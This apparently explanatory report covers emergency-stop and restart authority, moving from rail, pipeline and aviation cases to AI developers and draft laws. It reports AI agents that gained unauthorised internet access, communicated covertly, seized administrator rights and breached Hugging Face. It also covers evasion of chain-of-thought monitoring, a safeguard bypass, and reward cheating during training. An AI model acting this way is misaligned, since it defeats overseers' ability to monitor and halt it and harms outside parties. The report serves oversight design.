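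Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change. After that, xAI had good reason to check whether its software enforced the review or whether the company merely relied on employees to comply.

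In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could examine every change, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions is a useful way to review changes after the fact because it leaves a record outside the company and delays nobody. It works only if the published text matches the instructions Grok is using.

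A strict ban on unreviewed changes could delay urgent fixes. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, and a company that needs a similar fix may have no reviewer available at that hour. One solution is to let the monitoring team restore an earlier published version without approval, but require a second person to approve any new wording. The xAI statement doesn't specify whether its monitoring team may restore earlier versions. If the team can only watch and report, it will be in much the same position as the LME's night shift.

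### Discouraging misuse

The obvious response to people who abuse an emergency stop is to punish them. The train company Greater Anglia threatened fines of up to £1,000 after recording 219 false passenger alarms in 2018. *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) describes all 219 as malicious. The Gazette (2019), a local newspaper, calls them activations "without reason" and quotes the company's head of safety, who said that some passengers had fallen asleep and missed their stop. Those passengers were wrong to pull the alarm, but "malicious" seems a strong word for them.

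Train companies disagree about what counts as misuse of an emergency alarm. The BBC's *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help* describes Sam Jennings, a wheelchair user who often couldn't leave her train because staff hadn't brought a ramp. Southern, the train company, said she would have been justified in using the alarm and that it "generally trusted passengers' judgement", but Greater Anglia listed wanting to get off the train as an example of misuse. In 2021, the East Anglian Daily Times reported 89 activations on Greater Anglia trains in about five months. The company classed most as malicious, but 13% came from customers who wanted help.

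A penalty for every needless stop would therefore punish honest people too, and others would learn to wait until they were certain. Suppose an operator at the retailer fears a penalty and lets the agent run until she is at least 50% sure of a fault. If she ignores a 40% chance of a fault at 2:40 and nobody intervenes before the day shift, the company loses $51,200 on average, whereas stopping the agent would have cost an average of $9,000 in needless delay. The company should punish only people who knew that nothing was wrong.

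| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for any needless stop | Deters pranks if the company can find the culprit | Makes unsure people wait |
| Penalty for a knowingly false stop | Deters pranks if the company can find the culprit | Small, if people trust the company to tell the difference |
| Identification by a login made before the emergency | Makes culprits easy to find | Almost none |
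| Two-person rule | Blocks anyone acting alone | Delays every stop and blocks some |

The two-person rule slows honest use the most. Even if any two of three off-duty colleagues are enough, the average wait of 1.8 minutes costs the retailer $720 each time the fault is real. A login at the start of the shift probably deters most employee pranks without causing that delay.

There is little evidence on penalties. The Hindu reported that railway police in one Indian division caught 293 people misusing alarm chains by June 2019, compared with 275 in the same period a year earlier. They collected an average of about 500 rupees from each. The fines don't seem to have reduced misuse, but the police may have been trying harder to catch people.

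Another approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. On British trains, the driver can continue to the next platform after a passenger sets off the alarm. Under BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail*, the train stops automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm, so a passenger in a real emergency doesn't depend on the driver noticing it.

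### A register of exceptions

Frequent misuse may mean that the normal procedure is too slow. ATSB's *Overuse of emergency/distress calls by [Operator]'s suburban train drivers to Network Control*, a report to Australia's transport safety investigator, concerns drivers who allegedly make emergency calls about minor problems. The person who reported them said that drivers call the emergency button the "jump the queue" button because it gets them past other drivers waiting to speak to the control room. Disciplining the drivers might stop these calls, but it would not remove the queue.

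A company can find such problems by keeping a register of exceptions, its temporary departures from normal rules and safeguards. Each entry needs an owner, who has to end or renew the exception, as well as a reason, an expiry time and a count of how often the same exception has occurred. The retailer's register might look like this:

| Exception | Owner | Reason | Expires | Times this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
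| Automatic trigger raised from 10 to 20 times the normal refund rate | Refunds manager | Product recall | 6 p.m. today | 4 |
| Large refunds go out without a staff check | Customer service manager | Two people off sick | 9 a.m. Monday | 2 |
| Night operator works without a spare security key | Head of IT | Lost key | Friday noon | 1 |

The four exceptions in the first entry deserve attention because, if the retailer expected to raise the trigger about once a quarter, it would do so four or more times by chance in only about 2% of quarters. All four were made for product recalls, which suggests that the refund rate is a poor measure of a fault during recalls. A trigger that counts double payments against the same order number would also work during recalls, so the exception would no longer be necessary. If the four reasons had been unrelated, the retailer could learn less about the rule from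 them, and they might mean that the refunds manager agrees to exceptions too easily.

The LME had the information for such an entry. An internal report in October 2021 recorded that staff had at times suspended the price bands since March, during volatile trading in tin and copper, because they couldn't adjust the bands by hand fast enough. They called this an "interim measure", and the report noted that it left the market exposed to errors. The exchange hoped that a new trading platform would help but had no firm date for it, so the interim measure had no end date. Meanwhile, another team was considering whether to tighten the bands.

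The staff also knew of a possible remedy. At 3:38 a.m. on 8 March, just over an hour before the suspension, a member of the Hong Kong team emailed London to suggest an extra-wide setting instead of suspending the bands, but nobody was awake to read it. If someone had asked the same question after the third or fourth suspension in 2021, the exchange could have considered the idea when there was no emergency.

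A register can fail if people renew entries out of habit. The retailer could allow two renewals, after which the owner must change the rule or withdraw the exception. People may also fail to recognize a familiar shortcut as an exception, as the LME's staff evidently did. The control software should therefore create an entry automatically whenever someone weakens a safeguard, and the owner can fill in the reason the next morning.

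## Approving the restart

Restart authority is the right to decide that a halted system may run again. Under the authority table, a suspended refund agent stays off until someone with that authority ends the suspension. One operator can stop the agent on a suspicion, but restarting it should require evidence and usually a second person, because the decision is no longer urgent and the fault may still be there.

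A version of the approval test shows how much longer a restart can wait for approval than a suspension can. Suppose the $15,000 cost of a needless suspension builds up evenly over ten hours, or $25 a minute. If someone restarts the agent while the fault remains, it will overpay by $400 a minute for the 37 minutes that detection, investigation and suspension take, a loss of $14,800. If there is a 20% chance that the fault remains, and a second person would catch half of the bad restarts, asking that person saves $1,480 on average. It is therefore worth waiting up to 59 minutes for an answer, compared with about four and a half minutes for approval to suspend the agent.

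*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of AI agents, argues that evidence too thin to justify a restart can still justify a narrow emergency stop, and that the restriction should then stay in place. It also describes a design in which one agent proposes repairs and a separate process that the agents can't modify approves them. The law offers designers little guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found no complete account of when a halted system may resume. Anthropic did, however, restore two withdrawn models in stages in mid-2026.

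### Two restarts at Enbridge

On 25 July 2010, Line 6B, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge restarted it twice before discovering the rupture. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in its report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. When another of its pipelines ruptured in 1991, control-room staff explained away the alarms and pumped oil into the break for more than an hour. Enbridge then required operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes.

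Line 6B burst at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, while staff were shutting it down for a planned ten-hour break. Several alarms went off, including one from the leak-detection software. The analyst who interpreted the software's alarms blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour that leaves part of the pipe unfilled and can look like a leak on the instruments. The leak alarm cleared once the oil stopped flowing, as it does after any shutdown, and the operators stopped worrying. A shift lead who came on duty that evening said nobody told him about the alarm.

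The next operator started the line at 4:04 a.m., and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation and, with a shift lead, told the operator to keep pumping past the ten-minute limit. Another shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time for refilling the pipe. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that the line had drained, "or else I'm leaking". The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons when they shut the line down after an hour.

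At 6:35 a.m., a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and brought the analyst into the call. Enbridge's procedure for suspected column separation called for field staff to check for a leak before the supervisor allowed a restart. But its procedure for leak alarms allowed the line to restart without approval if the alarm was "false". The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable during column separation, so he was using his diagnosis of column separation to dismiss an alarm that was evidence against it. The supervisor told them to try again. Nobody went to look at the pipe, and the second restart ran from 7:20 to 7:52.

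The morning shift still had doubts. At 10:16, a shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because "We haven't had any phone calls", and he agreed to a third start. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening, but nobody contacted Enbridge until 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture, when a gas company worker called to report oil running into a creek.

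The pipeline released about 843,000 gallons, and Enbridge had pumped 81% of that into the broken line during the two restarts. By 2012, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

The second restart had an approver, so a two-person rule alone would not have prevented it. The shift lead and the supervisor both relied on the analyst, who later told investigators that it was the operator's job to judge from the pressures whether there was a leak. A second person is useful only if they check something for themselves. The field inspection that Enbridge's procedure required would have prevented the restart.

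A restart rule also has to cover routine starts that follow an unexplained alarm. The 4:04 start was scheduled, so nobody thought of it as restarting a halted system. It lasted about twice as long as the later one and probably released more oil.

The federal pipeline regulator rejected Enbridge's first plan for the next restart within a day because the plan didn't show that the rest of the line was free of immediate threats. It required at least four excavations and a pressure test, then authorised a staged restart at reduced pressure from 27 September.

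### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also required specified fixes before a restart. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The agency repeatedly said it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline" (FAA, 2021).

The FAA (2020) matched seven safety issues to the corrections each required. In both 737 MAX crashes, a false reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down, and MCAS had kept repeating the command. The corrected software compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA also found that the aircraft would be safe after an unlikely computer failure only if the pilots reacted in time, and it required Boeing to correct that too.

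The FAA had approved the original design, so it had reason to doubt its own judgment. It appointed a board to review the fixes, made up of experts who had played no part in that approval. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), some of them worked for the FAA, so the board was not entirely independent of the agency. The board delivered its final report on 17 November 2020, and the FAA lifted the grounding the next day.

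That still didn't put any aircraft back in service. Airlines first had to install the changes, test both sensors on every aircraft and train their pilots, while FAA staff inspected each newly built MAX in person. A company with ten copies of an agent likewise needs to approve the fix and then check that every copy has it, because a copy can be missed, as when Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight servers.

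In April 2021, Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying certain MAX aircraft because of a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power control unit. Even a 20-month review covers only the faults that someone thought to look for, so people need to keep the authority to stop a system after it restarts.

An organization that refuses to set a restart date can still set deadlines for the work. The retailer can give its engineer until four in the morning to report what he has found, as long as nobody has promised that the agent will be running by five.

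### When the halted service is vital

The case for a slow restart is weaker when people depend on the halted system. If each minute of downtime cost the retailer $400 instead of $25, waiting for a second person would be worthwhile only if it took less than four minutes.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* says a repair must keep risk below a ceiling and service above a floor. The refund agent can stay off overnight without much harm, so its service floor is close to zero. A hospital's drug-dispensing system has a high floor. If staff can supply only half the wards by hand, leaving the system off may be more dangerous than running it with a suspected fault.

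The head pharmacist should then be able to restart part of the system on weaker evidence, perhaps for the emergency wards only, with a nurse checking every dose. The hospital should decide in advance which services qualify, since managers under pressure will be tempted to call everything vital.

### The objection that slow restarts discourage stopping

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people avoid the emergency stop because it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the system run or find a workaround. For example, some truck drivers switch off automatic braking near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. He proposes an "intervention" button that suspends the automation for a set time. The automation then resumes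 and signals that it has done so.

Herrmann reasons from examples and does not measure how often people avoid stopping, but the retailer's figures support him. If a heavy restart procedure raised the cost of a needless stop from $15,000 to $60,000, stopping the agent at 2:40 would be justified only above a 32% chance of a real fault, instead of about 10%. The operator would then be right to let suspicious behaviour continue more often, even if she did not fear blame.

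The retailer can avoid this by matching the restart procedure to the size of the stop.

| What stopped | Who may restart it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, paused for up to 20 minutes | The operator, once per alert | Ten recent payments that match their orders |
| One agent, suspended | A duty manager, on the on-call engineer's proposal | The full checklist |
| Several agents or all of them | The head of operations, after a review by someone outside the teams that run them | The checklist for each agent, and an order for restarting them |

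The operator should pause the agent before investigating, because her 12-minute investigation costs $1,440 on average if the agent keeps paying but only about $300 if it is paused. Each alert allows only one restart because Enbridge's staff kept trying to restart.

Whether a pause should end by itself depends on the cause. In another of Herrmann's examples, a driver interrupts automatic parking until a group of children has passed. The car is working properly and the danger goes away, so parking can safely resume. A faulty refund agent, however, will still be faulty after 20 minutes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that ends when a stated condition is met or, optionally, when time runs out. For a suspected fault, the retailer should let the agent resume only when the condition is met. If the operator hasn't cleared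 the agent within 20 minutes, the pause should become a suspension.

### A restart checklist

The person proposing a restart should be able to show five things:

1. Someone has preserved the evidence. This comes first because repairs can overwrite the logs, settings and queued work that explain the fault.
2. The cause is known or contained. If nobody can find it, the agent might still restart without the tool that did the damage. A saved earlier version is not enough by itself. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) requires both the restored state and the agent's next action to meet their conditions.
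3. Someone has cleared the queued work, including scheduled tasks, half-finished payments and old approvals. As *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns, a restored agent may rely on a check that no longer holds.
4. The first period of running has limits, and it lasts long enough to reveal a remaining fault. If a fault affected one refund in fifty, the agent would have to make 149 correct refunds in a row before the chance of missing it fell below 5%.
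5. The conditions for stopping again are in writing, and at least one of them triggers automatically.

The approver should personally check at least one item against an outside record.

### The refund agent's restart

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. the agent starts paying some customers twice, and the alert fires at 2:20. The operator pauses the agent at 2:21, and by 2:26 the payment provider's records show that payments have stopped. At 2:33 she finds that two of the last ten refunds were duplicates, so she turns the pause into a suspension. The control software copies the logs, settings and queue to storage that the agent can't change.

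By 3:30, the on-call engineer has found the cause. The version installed the previous afternoon resends a payment if the bank takes more than ten seconds to confirm it, and the bank's nightly maintenance slows confirmations from 2:00 to 3:00. He loads last month's version into a test environment, replays the night's requests with slow confirmations, and gets no duplicate payments.

He then checks the 140 queued refunds against the payment provider's records and marks the 23 that have already gone through as paid. He also deletes the scheduled retries and restores the list of stolen cards, whose entries expired while the agent was off.

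At 4:50 he sends the completed checklist to the duty manager, who compares ten queued refunds with the provider's records and finds another that the bank has already paid. She refuses the restart. The engineer checks the whole queue again, finds three more, and sends her the corrected list. She approves the restart at 5:30. Her review has taken 40 minutes, less than the 59 justified by the earlier figures, and the delay has cost $1,000.

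The agent restarts on last month's version with refunds capped at $100 a minute. At an average of $40 each, that allows 150 refunds an hour. The software will suspend the agent if it pays two refunds on the same order number, and the operator will suspend it if refunds reach twice their normal rate. After a second suspension, only the head of operations can approve another restart.

By 6:30 the agent has made 150 correct refunds, and the duty manager lifts the cap for the day. But those refunds all went through while the bank was confirming payments quickly, so they can't show how the agent will behave during the bank's maintenance. The night operator restores the cap at 1:45 the next morning and checks every refund against its order number until the maintenance ends at 3:00.

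## How AI companies and governments assign the power to halt a model

A retailer's night operator can halt only the retailer's own use of a model. The company that built the model can halt a training run, an internal test or every customer's access. Governments have started to claim some of that power, sometimes without a law written for the purpose.

### Three early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found that agents had accessed the internet where OpenAI had barred them from doing so. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what happened next.

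On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can hack, and found the agents were leaving each other messages on a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The report doesn't give their reasons, but they may have thought a hacking test was bound to set off security alarms.

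Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

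OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating. They repaired the service and let the agents go back to work. Similarly, nobody told Enbridge's night shift lead about the leak alarm. Whoever approves a restart can check only the faults they have heard of, so they should have to read every earlier warning about the same model, including those from other teams.

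Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations only after another internal alert on 19 July, 22 days after its on-call staff had advised against a stop. On 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI took ten more days to shut down every version of the model. It blocked the evaluation from running on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Staff then found another version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or test. Without such tools, a person who orders a halt may not know how many copies of the model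 are running.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post, published the same day, says "should have", which fits the dates better.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a new procedure for monitoring models and pausing their activity. Software monitors the model's internal activity, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

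The monitoring covers any evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It covers all tool use by Astra, a newer and more dangerous model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

On 27 June the on-call staff considered whether a stop was required. Under the new rule, they would instead have had to show that the alarm was false, which they couldn't have done because the agents were misusing the shared service.

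This is close to the default-to-stop principle, but a person still has to act, so the activity continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation when paged staff don't respond within a short time, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. The rule also gives the job to three teams. OpenAI promises in the technical report to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restoring work, and its blog post mentions clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, but neither document names the roles. Until OpenAI settles this, each team might wait for the others.

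The two half-hours add up to an hour, not counting the time before monitoring detects anything or the time needed to carry out the pause. OpenAI's timeline of the incident shows how much the agents could do in an hour. The table's last column assumes that monitoring detects each activity as soon as it starts, and that the alert and the pause each take the full 30 minutes.

| What the agents did | Time it took | Effect of the new limits |
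|---|---|---|
| Gained administrator rights on an OpenAI service and created two accounts for themselves | 22 minutes | Finished before the alert |
| Sent a file to Hugging Face, extracted credentials and shared them with other agents | 29 minutes | Finished before the alert |
| Made a first change on an outside site, then built and used a relay there | 50 minutes | Finished before the pause |
| Spread from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers | Under 13 hours | Interrupted early |
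| Regained internet access, then extracted the first data from Hugging Face | About 76 hours | Stopped before the break-in |

An hour is therefore enough only if the monitoring catches the preparations before the theft of credentials. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this calculation with hindsight, and the next group of agents may prepare less openly or for less time.

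The procedure also depends on monitoring that a model might learn to evade. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found a chain of thought does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

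OpenAI could shorten the delay by pausing first and investigating afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paused evaluation wastes $20,000 of computing an hour and that 95 in 100 alerts are false. Half-hour pauses would then waste an average of $9,500 per alert on false alarms. Pausing first saves money on average if a real incident would do more than $190,000 of damage in that half-hour. For a large training run that wastes $1 million an hour when idle, the threshold would be $9.5 million. An immediate pause is therefore easier to justify for a hacking test than for the company's biggest training run.

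OpenAI did halt some training in the summer of 2026, but more slowly and deliberately. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research systems. It then let work resume case by case, giving priority to safety research, much like the graded restarts described earlier. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

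"Pause" can also mean stopping only some of the work on a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Perez points out that development of the model continued. An auditor told that a company has paused a model should ask for a list of the runs that stopped.

### What other developers have committed to

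Most developers' published safety policies cover whether to build or release a model, and address stopping one that is already running in much less detail. The table is based on Perez's reading of four company documents.

| Document | When the company would hold back | Provision for a model already running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | It halts further development at a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified safeguards | Containment, such as restricted permissions |
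| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | It delays development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about competitors | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | It withholds a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard | It drops an unsuitable use, fixes the problem or discontinues the system | Overseers must know when and how to interrupt it |

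None of the four requires the developer to build a way to interrupt a model. Microsoft's 2022 standard, which covers AI products in general, comes closest to what an operator needs. It has developers describe how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place the system runs. An operator needs that last figure to work out her time budget.

Anthropic has relied more on detecting bad behaviour than on automatic shutdown. Axios reports that the company's software can flag suspicious activity, hold up risky actions and alert a person. A report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, describes a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. A rule requiring a fast response doesn't help against an attack that nobody detects. The research non-profit METR spent three weeks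 attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. That response leaves open who would order a pause if the safeguards failed. Perez notes that at the end of August Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions to its own training, neither of which it had announced at the time. In February it rolled back a model's training after finding that the model earned rewards by cheating, and in April it froze some of its training environments.

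In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (September 2025), Hastings-Woodhouse observed that xAI's risk framework listed its tests for dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger a response. A year later, executives of xAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and recommends layers of internal controls and outside audits. Perez found no provision in it for halting a system.

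To fill this gap, a developer needs an authority table like the retailer's, with separate rows for evaluations, training runs, internal use and public access. A single responder can reasonably stop an evaluation, because a needless stop wastes only some computing time. Cutting off public access would disrupt many businesses at once, so the approval test allows a longer wait for a second opinion, as long as harm isn't spreading.

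### Letting any staff member halt a training run

The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May might have stopped the run itself under a rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether the government should do this.

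Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would contact one designated person, who would carry out the halt. Within the hour, the staff member would have to send a justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume training. Before the board decided, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe.

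The President could also order a halt, but only through the same designated person, because the data centres would have no outside connection that could carry a remote command.

The designated person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This also makes them less likely to turn into an approver, because someone who knows little about the model is in no position to second-guess the stop.

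Relying on one person creates a weak point, so the project should either let staff call any of three people or give staff a button that halts the run directly.

An employee working for a rival could sabotage the project by repeatedly stopping it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, with the risk or compliance team required to review each request quickly. She rejects this for the most cautious version of the scheme because some researchers think an AI system could escape control within hours or even minutes. That idea is speculative, but if it is right, a review would come too late. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour limits the disruption a saboteur can cause.

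Even so, the run should stay paused after the hour until someone with restart authority has looked at the evidence, just as the retailer's refund agent stays paused. This would let a saboteur cause longer delays, but login records would show who ordered each stop.

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on stop-work rules and on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. These precedents are encouraging, but a Toyota worker can usually see the fault. An engineer who sees a model behaving oddly may be as unsure as a pilot on an unstable approach, and as inclined to continue.

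### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without using any law designed for stopping AI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which was the same model without the filters that sent Fable 5 requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* traces the order to the evening of 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials. Amazon had a report on how to get around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

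Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

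The two sides disagree about whether the stop was justified. Anthropic argued that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

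A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the fault or paused access itself. An official said other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

The government published no specific finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the stop was needless or late. Its timing weakens the government's case, though. The stop came at ten at night, which was seven and a half hours too late if the danger really allowed only 90 minutes. If the danger could wait that long, the government had time to write down its evidence.

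The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't sort them by nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and locking out people who could repair a fault may prolong the fault. Developers should find out in advance which groups of users they can cut off separately, because a government may ask them to cut off a group that their software can't separate.

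Access came back in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the known bypass, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The company also agreed to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. These are sensible conditions for a restart, but nobody had set them beforehand, so Anthropic couldn't have known on 12 June what it would have to do to restore access.

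### Who decides under AI laws and bills

Few laws settle such questions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found only seven with a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

The exact proportion, seven in forty, doesn't mean much. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop, and counting them as one would make it seven in 28. The seven also include very different kinds of stops. The Californian law, for instance, makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content. Only three of the seven deal with halting an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization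 and the Vietnamese law.

The table compares who may decide under these three laws and under a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Text | Who decides | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | The person whom the deploying company assigns to oversee a high-risk system | That person's judgment |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | The deploying company, which must suspend its own use | It has reason to think the system presents a risk |
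| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforcement of the developer's duties |
| Korean informatization act | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnamese AI law | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined "covered incident" |

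Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar. Article 26 sets out when the company using the system must suspend it. Together they resemble emergency stop authority, but each customer can stop only its own use. If a bank finds that its loan-scoring system has gone wrong, its overseer can stop the bank's use and the bank must inform the provider and the authorities, but other banks can keep using the same system. No public authority may press the article 14 button, although authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. The Act phases in its duties, so a company needs to check when each one starts to apply to its system.

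Korea's law gives the power to stop a system to so many agencies that none is clearly responsible. Whoever receives a request must comply unless they have good cause not to, but Perez doubts that power divided this way would work in a real emergency. On a US oil platform, by contrast, everyone must know who has ultimate work authority.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Because their role is only consultative, neither could block an order, but waiting for their responses could delay one.

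The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. It would also let the Secretary order such measures after a covered incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, including a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

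The measures must be proportionate, so an order might begin by disabling one capability or reducing the model's computing power. The government would have no direct means of halting the model, so the company would carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could then inspect the company's systems to check.

According to Anadolu Agency, the bill applies to developers that sell outside access to a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It therefore might not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, which OpenAI used only for its own research. It could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which was a commercial product.

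The government would also have to learn of the incident in time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days, so a developer could meet that deadline after a similar incident had ended.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents, but neither lets the state halt the model. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a voluntary EU code that allows two days for reporting serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for serious security breaches. These deadlines are far too long for stopping an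 incident in progress, though the reports can still be used to learn from it.

Congress has considered a second proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one version, and on 24 September Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

### Whether governments should be able to order a stop

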